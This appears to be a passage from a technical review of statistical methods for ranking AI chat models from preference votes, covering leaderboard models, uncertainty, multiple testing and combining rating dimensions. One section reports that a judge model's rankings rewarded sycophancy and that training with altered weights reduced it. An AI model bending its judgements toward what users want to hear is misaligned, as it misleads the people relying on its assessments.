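u*ᵢ*(*x*) = *a**ᵢ* + *b**ᵢ*₁*x*₁ + *b**ᵢ*₂*x*₂ + …

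With tags, each *x* is 1 if the prompt has the tag and 0 otherwise. The constant *a**ᵢ* is the model's utility for a prompt with no tags. Only differences between models matter, so each set of coefficients averages zero across models. Ten models and ten tags give 99 free parameters.

To find the possible ranks for a given prompt, the method first computes intervals for the utility gaps, with a 95% probability that all the intervals are correct. It uses resampling to estimate how the errors in the coefficients vary together, then simulates many sets of errors. In each set, it records the largest error in any gap, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these maxima sets the width of all the intervals. The clear gaps then determine each model's possible ranks, as in the rank sets for NARRA-Gym.

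Avelar Menendez and colleagues applied this to ten models from an Arena dataset of about 140,000 votes, leaving out ties. The estimated ranks for prompts with a single tag, with 95% sets in brackets, include these:

| Model | Code | Creativity | Specificity | Math |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1 to 4) | 3 (2 to 7) | 3 (2 to 9) | 3 (1 to 7) |
| Grok 4 | 5 (3 to 8) | 1 (1 to 2) | 1 (1 only) | 2 (1 to 7) |
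| Qwen-Max | 1 (1 to 4) | 4 (2 to 9) | 10 (6 to 10) | 1 (1 to 7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 (1 to 8) | 7 (2 to 9) | 5 (2 to 9) | 4 (1 to 7) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9 to 10) | 10 (10 only) | 8 (2 to 10) | 9 (7 to 10) |

Most of the sets are wide, so the data do not support a full order in any of these columns, but some differences are clear. When Avelar Menendez and colleagues combined several tags to describe a complex coding task, Grok 4 ranked last with no uncertainty about its place. It ranked first, also with no uncertainty, for a combination describing a creative task, a difference that one overall score would hide.

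These results assume that tags have additive effects, so that a "complexity" tag changes a system's utility by the same amount for a coding prompt as for a poem. Real prompts may rarely have exactly one tag, in which case the table's estimates come mostly from prompts with several. The study also treats the turns of one conversation as independent votes, which probably makes the sets too narrow. Each set in the table has 95% confidence by itself, so around five of the 100 sets for the ten models and ten tags could be wrong.

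Avelar Menendez and colleagues also used prompt length as the only characteristic, with five older models and about 55,000 votes. For prompts under 14 tokens, GPT-4-1106 was clearly first and Vicuna-7b clearly last. Above 1,127 tokens, every model could have had any rank from 1 to 5. The uncertainty is very large for long prompts because the method fits a straight line to each model's utility, and the effect of any error in the slope grows in proportion to prompt length. The result therefore does not show that the five models handle long prompts equally well.

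### Scores without the Bradley–Terry assumption

The method of Frauen and colleagues first uses a machine learning model to predict how likely each outcome is for each prompt and pair of systems. The analyst then picks a rule for turning these probabilities into scores and averages the scores over the prompts.

One possible rule scores each system by its average win rate against all the others. Another chooses the utilities whose differences are closest to the predicted log-odds, which gives the Bradley–Terry scores when that model holds and a well-defined approximation otherwise. A third scores each system by the share of time a hypothetical user would spend on it if they kept switching between systems, favouring the ones people prefer.

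The machine learning model's mistakes carry over into the scores. Debiased machine learning uses the actual votes to correct for them. For each vote, it takes the difference between the outcome and the prediction, divides it by the chance that the site would collect a vote on that pair for that prompt, and multiplies the result by how strongly the prediction affects the score. The division gives more weight to votes on combinations of pair and prompt that the site rarely samples.

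Suppose there are 100 prompts, half about coding and half ordinary chat. A truly beats B on 80% of the coding prompts and 40% of the chat prompts, so its average win rate is 60%. The site collects votes on 80% of the coding prompts but only 20% of the chat prompts, which gives 40 coding votes and 10 chat votes. The raw win rate is 72%, because coding dominates the votes. A crude machine learning model predicts 70% for everything. The correction is

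(40 × 0.1/0.8 + 10 × (−0.3)/0.2) / 100 = −0.10

and the corrected win rate is 70% − 10% = 60%, which is right even though both the votes and the predictions were misleading. In practice, the analyst also splits the data so that the machine learning model never predicts votes that it learned from.

In simulations with 1,000 samples, the correction reduced the error in Bradley–Terry scores from 0.62 to 0.25. The 95% intervals contained the true scores in 90% of runs with the correction, compared with only 9% without it. When the Bradley–Terry model was true, the best results came from a version that assumed it, because the flexible version is somewhat less precise. The flexible version did better when the model was false.

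Frauen and colleagues also analysed votes on 20 models and 32,980 prompts from Chatbot Arena. All three rules gave orders broadly similar to an earlier published ranking, but the Bradley–Terry scores differed from it the most. This shows only that the choice of rule can change the order, because the earlier ranking is not ground truth. The method requires every pair of models to have a reasonable chance of appearing for every kind of prompt, because dividing by a tiny probability makes the scores unstable. It cannot correct for unrecorded factors that affect whether people vote.

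### Leaderboards for voters who disagree

All these methods still rank models by some kind of average preference. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, want the top of the leaderboard to include a model that suits each large group of users. In their example with six models, a to f, 60% of users in one population rank them a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In a second population, tastes are much more mixed, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Each pair of models has the same win rate in both populations, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the order a, b, c, d, e, f for both.

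That order works well for someone in the second population who tries the top three models. In the first population, the top three are the three models that 40% of users like least.

Haghtalab and colleagues use a standard from voting theory called local stability. A top-*k* list is locally stable if, for every model outside it, at most 1/*k* of users prefer that model to everything on the list. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c, which is more than a third, so the list of those three fails. A ranking is stable only if its top-*k* list passes this test for every *k*.

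Their algorithm searches for a group of models that suits many users, sets aside the users who are well served, and repeats the search for the rest. It needs several comparisons from each user, roughly in proportion to *k*, because single votes from separate people, like those in HUMAINE, cannot distinguish the two populations.

The mathematical guarantee is weak because it allows the share of dissatisfied users to reach at least 16/*k*. This rules nothing out for lists of 16 models or fewer, and the guarantee for full rankings is even weaker. The algorithm did much better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues took 20 leading models and created groups of artificial users, with each group's preferences varying around the Bradley–Terry ranking for one of Arena's prompt categories. The overall Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top five when the variation was small or moderate,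 and for the top four when it was small. The algorithm's rankings passed for every *k*.

The simulation treats each category as a separate group of people, but the same person may ask for both code and poems. Real users may therefore disagree less than the simulated ones. A pluralistic ranking would also need a different explanation for readers, since a model might rank second because it suits the people who dislike the first.

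## Comparing and combining dimensions

A study that fits each dimension separately produces a table of utilities, with a row for each system and a column for each dimension. Readers can compare systems within a column. They may also want to know whether a system is better at coherence than at empathy, or to combine the columns into one score. Both are harder because each column has its own zero and unit.

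### The missing common unit

Suppose A is better than B by one unit of quality on both coherence and empathy, but judgements of empathy are twice as noisy. The Plackett–Luce model assumes the same amount of noise in every fit, so A's estimated lead is 1 on coherence (a 73% win rate) and 0.5 on empathy (62%). A true lead of half a unit on empathy, with the same noise as coherence, would produce the same rankings.

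Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, describe a fitted utility as the true utility multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the noise grows. An analyst can estimate only the product. Davis, Burton and Kragt, in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, use two choice experiments to show that arbitrary normalisation decisions change the reported parameters. They warn that researchers who forget this can misread their results.

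Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere gave the standard account of this confound in 1993. They proposed a two-step test, because two groups' estimates may differ only because one group chose less consistently. The analyst first fits both datasets together, using one set of utilities and a free multiplier for the second dataset. If this fits about as well as two separate fits, a difference in noise could explain the whole difference between the groups. The analyst then fixes the multiplier at 1 and checks whether the fit gets worse. With nine systems, two separate fits have 16 free utilities and the joint fit has nine free parameters, so the first step tests seven restrictions. With only two systems, the first step has no restrictions to test, because a multiplier can turn any utility gap into any other of the same sign.

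*Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?* applied the test to four datasets on choice of transport mode, which differed in whether the options had labels at the design and presentation stages. The first step found no significant difference in the coefficients. The second rejected equal noise, with a test statistic of 12.8 against a threshold of 7.82. (The paper's rounded log-likelihoods give 12.4, which is also above the threshold.) Labelling seems to have changed how consistently people chose, but not what they valued.

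The test is less informative when the two datasets cover different dimensions, because a system's lead on coherence need not equal its lead on empathy. If systems A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0 and −1 on coherence and 0.5, 0 and −0.5 on empathy, the multiplier could reflect noisier judgements of empathy, smaller differences in quality, or both. A failed first step is more informative, because a change in noise alone cannot alter the relative spacing of the systems. If B is a quarter of the way from C to A on coherence but three quarters of the way on empathy, B compares differently with A and C on the two dimensions, unless the difference is due to sampling error.

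Having the same raters judge the same replies again later can show where the noise comes from. Suppose model A beats model B on empathy 62% of the time. If all the noise came from momentary slips, raters would repeat their answer only 0.62² + 0.38² = 53% of the time. If they repeat it 90% of the time, most of the noise comes from stable differences between raters or replies, and asking raters to take more care would hardly widen the gap between A and B.

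Researchers could give utilities a common unit by adding the same pair of anchor items to every study, such as a story and a copy with two planted contradictions. If the gap in coherence utility between them is 2 in one study and 1 in another, the second study's judgements were probably twice as noisy, and the analyst can double its utilities before comparing the two. Comparing coherence with empathy would require a second anchor pair, perhaps a story and a copy without its comforting lines. Someone would then have to decide how many contradictions are as bad as losing those lines, a value judgement that can't be derived from rankings of coherence and empathy.

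Giving each rater a personal noise level does not solve the problem either. Hess and Rose show that models with both random tastes and random noise levels are just models with a more flexible distribution of tastes, so a better fit does not show that raters differ in noise. They find it more promising to model noise using measured factors, such as features of the respondent or the choice task, although unmodelled differences in taste can still distort the results.

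Comparisons between dimensions also depend on where each scale's zero is set. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *POLYRATING*, showed this with Chatbot Arena's prompt categories, which raise the same problem as dimensions. They first fitted each category separately, following the site's convention of giving one model, Mixtral-8x7b, a score of 1,114 in every fit. Because Mixtral is weak in Chinese, this raised the other models' Chinese scores, so that 97 of 114 models seemed to do better in Chinese than overall, and GPT-4o gained 52 points.

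Dekoninck and colleagues fit all the categories together. Each model has a base score and an adjustment for each category, and a normal prior pulls the adjustments towards zero. In this fit, Mixtral lost 37 points in Chinese and GPT-4o lost 3. Only 67 models gained, and the only significant gains were for models from Chinese developers. But the prior sets the common zero for the adjustments, which in effect assumes that models are on average about as good at one task as at another. They acknowledge that if every model were bad at a task, the scores would not show it.

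### Halo effects and joint models

A rater who enjoyed a story may give it a high mark for coherence without thinking much about the plot. Psychologists call this a halo effect. It may be one reason PRISM-X found almost the same worths for preference and for feeling personalised. However, correlated dimensions do not prove a halo effect, since a good system may do well on most of them.

In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), LLM judges' scores for different essay traits, such as organisation or style, had correlations of 0.48 to 0.79. The study attributes most of this to real ability, because good writers tend to do well on every trait. To try to isolate the rest, it measured the correlation that remained after a fitted model had accounted for the expected scores. This averaged 0.26 for the judges.

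Even this measure depends heavily on the fitted model. For the same human raters, the remaining correlation was 0 to 0.26 when the model used only human scores and 0.36 to 0.59 when it used human and LLM scores together. Halo estimates from different studies are therefore not comparable.

Averaging scores by model makes dimensions look even more alike. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) collected ratings of 776 conversations with seven models. Across conversations, response quality correlated with task completion at 0.79, and understanding correlated with overall satisfaction at 0.67. Across the seven models' average scores, the correlation between understanding and satisfaction rose to 0.95, which was the lowest correlation of any dimension with satisfaction. Two dimensions can therefore rank models almost identically and still measure different things about a single conversation.

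NARRA-Gym could not separate a halo from real quality, because only one person rated each story. If that person gave high marks for both coherence and empathy, the story may have had both qualities, or the rater may simply have liked it. With several raters per story, an analyst can check whether raters who score a story unusually high on one dimension also do so on the other. Researchers could also ask different people to judge different dimensions, so that one rater's halo cannot link the two sets of scores.

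Fitting each dimension separately also leaves out the correlation between their errors. Suppose A leads B on both coherence and empathy, with a standard error of 0.57 for each lead, roughly as in NARRA-Gym. If the errors are independent, the standard error is 0.81 for the difference between the two leads and 0.40 for their average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, because the same raters liked the same stories, the standard error falls to 0.36 for the difference and rises to 0.54 for the average. Treating the dimensions as independent therefore makes a system's overall score look more certain than it is. Analysts can avoid this without a new model by resampling raters and refitting every dimension to each resample.

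A joint model directly estimates how the dimensions are related. It gives each system a utility on each dimension and assumes that each system's set of utilities comes from a multivariate normal distribution. The correlations in this distribution show whether systems that do well on one dimension tend to do well on another. A second set of correlations, between the noise terms across dimensions for the same rater and output, can represent halo effects if enough raters rank the same outputs.

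This lets data from one dimension improve the estimates for another. Suppose true utilities have a variance of 1 on both dimensions and a correlation of 0.8. If a system has a well-measured utility of 1 on coherence, we would expect 0.8 on empathy before seeing any empathy rankings, with a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If the empathy rankings alone give −0.2 with a standard error of 0.6, their variance is also 0.36, so the two estimates get equal weight. The joint estimate is their average, 0.3, and its standard error falls to 0.42.

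This borrowing would help most on dimensions with little information, such as trust in HUMAINE, where 65% of answers were ties. But it also makes unusual systems look more ordinary. If the system above is coherent but cold, the joint model understates its weakness. In Dekoninck and colleagues' tests on Chatbot Arena, borrowing from other prompts reduced the cost of scoring a new category by 38% to 77%, but most of the models tested had fairly even profiles.

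A small study cannot estimate many correlations. Eleven dimensions have 11 variances and 55 correlations between systems' utilities, not counting any for the noise. Even if we knew nine systems' utilities exactly, an observed correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.9. A simpler model with one general quality factor and a separate remainder for each dimension needs only 22 parameters, but it assumes that nothing else links the dimensions.

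### Three hundred and ninety-six comparisons

Nine models form 36 pairs, so eleven dimensions give 36 × 11 = 396 comparisons. If all nine models were equally good on every dimension, about 20 of these comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level. The two aggregates in NARRA-Gym would add 72 comparisons.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 5% by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of about 0.00013 for each test. The chance of even one false finding is then at most 5%, however the tests depend on each other. A gap has to be at least 3.8 standard errors from zero to pass, instead of 2. With NARRA-Gym's approximate standard error of 0.57, this raises the required win rate from 75% to 90%, which corresponds to a utility gap of 2.2.

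Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer differences. The analyst sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/396, the next with 0.05/395 and so on, and stops at the first that is not below its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest p-value is below 0.05 × *k*/396, then reports the first *k* differences. If it reports 40, the threshold for the last one is about 0.005. The usual proof requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way, and comparisons between pairs that share a model may not meet this condition. A version that works under any dependence divides the thresholds by about 6.6 for 396 tests.

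These methods do not account for how strongly the dimensions overlap. If raters give nearly the same ranking on all eleven dimensions, the study has far fewer than 396 independent chances of error. Resampling by rater can account for this if the analyst bases the threshold on the largest error among all 396 gaps, much as Avelar Menendez and colleagues did for Chatbot Arena. But twelve raters are too few for this to work reliably.

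Deciding in advance what to compare helps more. A team that only wants to know whether its new model beats its old one has only eleven comparisons to make, and the Bonferroni threshold falls from 3.8 standard errors to 2.8.

### Three routes to an overall score

Analysts can combine dimensions before the fit, after it, or not at all. For NARRA-Gym's two aggregates, Huang and colleagues averaged each rater's scores and ranked the models before the fit. An analyst could instead fit each dimension separately and average the utilities. In HUMAINE, PRISM-X and Chatbot Arena, raters choose the output they prefer overall, so analysts don't need to combine dimensions.

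The results can disagree even with two systems and ten raters. Suppose the raters score A and B on two dimensions and also name an overall favourite:

| Raters | Coherence (A, B) | Empathy (A, B) | Average (A, B) | Overall favourite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 3 | 4, 2.5 | A |
| 3 | 5, 3 | 3, 4 | 4, 3.5 | two choose A, one chooses B |
| 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | B |

Six of the ten raters give A the higher average score, so ranking the averages puts A ahead by ln(6/4) = 0.41. When each dimension is fitted separately, A leads by 0.41 on coherence, but B wins 7 to 3 on empathy and leads by 0.85. Averaging the two utilities therefore puts B ahead by 0.22. The raters split 5 to 5 on their overall favourite, so fitting those choices makes the systems equal.

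The raters in the middle row cause the disagreement. They think A is two points more coherent and B is one point more empathetic. Averaging their scores favours A because its lead is larger, while the separate fits record only one win for each system. When they answer the overall question, they weigh the two dimensions themselves, and one of them cares enough about empathy to choose B.

Averaging scores assumes that a point on coherence counts as much as a point on empathy. But it keeps each person's scores together, so it distinguishes a public where everyone sees a trade-off between systems A and B from one where half the people prefer A on everything and the other half prefer B on everything. Averaging utilities loses this information and gives the most influence to the dimensions with the least noise. If A is one unit better on coherence and B is one unit better on empathy, but empathy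 is twice as noisy, the fitted leads are 1 for A and 0.5 for B. The average puts A ahead by 0.25, although their true leads are equal. The problem is worse when a system is unbeaten on one dimension, because its infinite utility there outweighs everything else.

Dividing each column by its standard deviation would give all the columns the same spread, but this is also arbitrary. A dimension on which the systems barely differ would have as much influence as one on which they differ greatly, and adding one terrible system to the study would change the weights.

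An overall ranking is the best choice for predicting which system people will choose. It can reflect qualities that the rubric leaves out, and each rater can decide how much each quality matters. However, the result does not show how raters weighted those qualities, so a hospital that cares far more about trust than the average rater does cannot adjust an overall score to suit its needs.

### Weights, Pareto comparisons and Arrow's theorem

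With separate utilities, the hospital can choose its own weights. A weighted sum assumes that a gain on one dimension can always make up for a loss on another at a fixed rate. With equal weights, a system with utilities of 2 and −2 scores the same as one with 0 and 0. This trade-off may be reasonable between surprise and complexity, but a large gain in empathy is unlikely to make up for a story that makes no sense.

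Weights also have to convert between the dimensions' units, so saying that trust matters twice as much as coherence does not settle the weights. Overlapping dimensions give further hidden weight to whatever they share. A plain average of NARRA-Gym's eleven utilities gives the seven story dimensions 64% of the total weight, and it probably counts much the same opinion twice by including both satisfaction and perceived quality.

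A Pareto comparison needs no weights. It ranks one system above another if the first is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. It uses only the order of the systems within each dimension, so the units do not matter. It also leaves many pairs unordered, because a system that is even slightly worse on one dimension cannot rank above the other, however much better it is on the rest.

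Noise makes such losses common. If A is better than B on all eleven dimensions and each fitted order is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all eleven will be right only 31% of the time. However, an analyst who wants to claim that A is better on every dimension can run each test at the ordinary 5% level without a correction for multiple testing, because the claim requires all eleven tests to succeed.

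Analysts can narrow the choice further by asking which systems would come first under some set of positive weights. Suppose that on two dimensions A has utilities of 1 and −1, B has −1 and 1, and C has −0.2 and −0.2. Neither A nor B beats C on both dimensions, but C never comes first, because its weighted average is always −0.2 and at least one of the others always averages 0 or more. Rescaling the utilities on one dimension does not affect this result, since a different weight can cancel the change.

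Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 limits what any combination of rankings can achieve. Suppose coherence ranks three systems A, B, C, empathy ranks them B, C, A, and trust ranks them C, A, B. A beats B on two of the three dimensions, B beats C on two and C beats A on two, so a majority of dimensions gives no consistent order. Arrow proved that with at least three systems, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

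- It produces a complete and consistent ranking for every possible set of input rankings.
- It puts A above B whenever every input ranking does.
- It decides between A and B using only how the input rankings order those two.
- It does not always follow one particular input ranking.

(The third condition is also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it concerns the rule for combining rankings, whereas Luce's assumption concerns the odds of a choice.)

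Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when utilities contain distances as well as orders, if each voter's utilities have their own zero and unit. The same result applies to separate Plackett–Luce fits, with dimensions in place of voters. Someone must supply a common unit before the dimensions can be combined in a weighted sum. The sum does not need a common zero, because adding a constant to every model's utility on one dimension leaves the order of the totals unchanged.

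A Pareto comparison avoids the theorem because it does not require a complete ranking. Asking raters for an overall ranking does not avoid it, because someone still has to combine the raters' rankings. The Plackett–Luce model violates the third condition, because the order of A and B can depend on how each did against C. In practice, the theorem matters less when dimensions mostly agree, as they often seem to in these evaluations.

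### Learning the weights from rankings

If a study has both rubric scores and overall rankings of the same outputs, an analyst can estimate the weight of each rubric score in the overall ranking. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) did this with a linear Plackett–Luce model in *From Constitutions to Control*. They aimed to train language models rather than score finished systems, but the same calculation could show which qualities influence an overall ranking.

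The model replaces the utility of each output with a weighted sum of its rubric scores:

*r* = β₁*s*₁ + β₂*s*₂ + … + β₈₉*s*₈₉

At each choice stage, the probability of picking an output is proportional to e^*r*, where *r* is its utility. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and overconfidence a weight of −0.5. A reply that scores 3 for accuracy and 2 for overconfidence has a utility of 1.4, and one that scores 2 and 0 has a utility of 1.6. The second would rank above the first 55% of the time. More noise would shrink both weights by the same factor, so one extra point of accuracy would still make up for 1.6 points of overconfidence.

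Gaebler and colleagues started from Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn it into 329 rubric items, and kept 89 that varied enough in their tests or that they planned to adjust. Three language models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, produced the rankings. Each model scored the replies on the 89 items, then read the whole constitution and picked the reply that fitted it best. It repeated this with the remaining replies until it had ranked them all. This procedure matches the choice stages that the Plackett–Luce model assumes.

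Each language model produced 800 rankings, 200 in each of four settings:

| Setting | Replies per ranking | Choice stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback on work the user says they like or dislike | 5 | 800 |
| Choosing between two jobs for a person | 2 | 200 |
| Harmful requests | 4 | 600 |
| Political questions | 9 | 1,600 |

The total of about 3,200 stages is a reasonable amount of data for 89 weights, but half of them come from political questions. (Seven of GPT-OSS's rankings had incomplete scores, so refitting its weights from the released data uses 793.)

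The fitted weight on sycophancy (bending a judgement towards what the user wants to hear) was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The constitution discourages sycophancy, so Gemma's rankings seem to have rewarded a trait they should have penalised. A single overall score would have hidden this. But each weight describes the effect of one item with the other 88 held fixed, so overlap between items can also produce an unexpected sign.

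As a check, Gaebler and colleagues refitted the weights so that desirable items couldn't have negative weights and undesirable items couldn't have positive ones, leaving the two items on political arguments unconstrained. The later training results were similar. They also compared the fitted scores with those of five existing reward models. On harmful requests, the constrained scores for Gemma and Qwen had rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.91 with these models, about as high as the reward models' correlations with each other. For GPT-OSS the correlations were only 0.37 to 0.50, and agreement was generally lower in the other settings. Gaebler and colleagues caution that close agreement isn't necessarily good, since existing reward models may favour sycophancy too.

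They consider behaviour after training the more important test. They changed selected weights, used the new scores to choose replies, and trained each language model on the chosen replies. Penalising sycophancy reduced the difference between a model's ratings of the same work when the user liked it and when the user disliked it. The difference also shrank for written arguments, which the training had left out. Raising the weight on helpfulness made the models more helpful but also more harmful, so changing the weight did not remove the trade-off.

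These tests show that the weights can steer training, but not that they describe human preferences, because no people ranked the replies. Each language model also supplied both the rubric scores and the rankings, so a halo effect could have made the rubric seem to explain the rankings better than it does. An evaluation of finished systems would ideally have different people do the scoring and the ranking.

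### Finding criteria that nobody labelled

Gaebler and colleagues knew which qualities they wanted to weigh. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, instead look for hidden criteria in rankings that do not say which criterion the rater used. MoPLEx is also a method for training language models and does not score finished systems. It assumes that each ranking comes from one of *k* Plackett–Luce models, each with its own utilities:

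P(ranking) = α₁P₁(ranking) + … + α*ₖ*P*ₖ*(ranking)

where α₁ is the share of rankings that follow the first criterion, and so on.

The expectation–maximisation algorithm fits the mixture by alternating between two steps. The first calculates the probability that each ranking belongs to each criterion. Suppose one criterion gives systems A, B and C worths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The ranking A, B, C has a probability of 0.450 under the first criterion and 0.033 under the second. If the criteria are equally common, the ranking has a 93% chance of belonging to the first. The second step refits each criterion's utilities, counting this ranking as 0.93 of a ranking for the first criterion and 0.07 for the second.

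Short rankings may not contain enough information to separate the criteria raters use. Suppose half the raters rank four replies A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. If each rater sees only three of the replies, the data would be the same as if half ranked them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D, however many raters there were. Li and colleagues restate a theorem by Zhao, Piech and Xia that a mixture of *k* Plackett–Luce models is not identifiable from rankings of 2*k* − 1 items or fewer, meaning that different mixtures can produce the same data. Separating two criteria therefore requires rankings of at least four items, and separating four requires at least eight.

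MoPLEx lengthens the rankings by generating extra replies with an untrained base model and placing them all, unordered, below the replies that people or other judges ranked. This placement is an assumption, much like the pseudo-rankings used to keep utilities finite. Li and colleagues checked it with ranking models trained on each criterion, and over 81% of the generated replies scored below the existing ones. They also prove that longer rankings can make the mixture identifiable, but the proof covers rankings in which any reply could finish at the bottom, whereas only the generated replies do in the training data.

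The method was tested on two datasets whose true groups were known but hidden from the algorithm. UltraFeedback ranks four replies on helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, and the test used only cases where these criteria gave different rankings. Persona has pairwise choices from 12 demographic profiles.

| Result | UltraFeedback | Persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct group: MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% |
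| Correct group: mixtures of Bradley–Terry models | 26.6% to 27.2% | 18.3% to 19.6% |
| Correct group: random guessing | 25% | 8.3% |
| Correct order of pairs: MoPLEx | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Correct order of pairs: best alternative | 63.3% | 57.7% |

The paper's headline improvement of 43.7% in finding the groups is a difference in percentage points, between 70.9% and 27.2% on UltraFeedback. On Persona, accuracy in ordering pairs was 65.1% with rankings of 20 replies, 76.4% with 26 and 76.8% with 32. This fits the theorem, which requires at least 24 replies for 12 groups.

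Not all of the gain came from longer rankings. On UltraFeedback, MoPLEx ordered 70.7% of pairs correctly without the generated replies, compared with 65.5% for a version that used those replies but had only one Plackett–Luce model. The language model reads the text of the replies, so it can learn what counts as good on a criterion from many different prompts. The theorem doesn't take this into account. The mixture didn't help on every criterion. On truthfulness, it ordered 70.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.5% for an alternative that learned a single ranking.

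Li and colleagues gave the algorithm the right number of groups and used the hidden labels to match its groups to the real criteria. An evaluator without labels would have to choose the number of groups and work out what each one meant. A group might represent a type of rater, a kind of prompt, or a quality such as honesty.

An evaluator would also need long enough rankings to apply a mixture to finished systems. PRISM-X's rankings include four models, just enough to look for two hidden groups.
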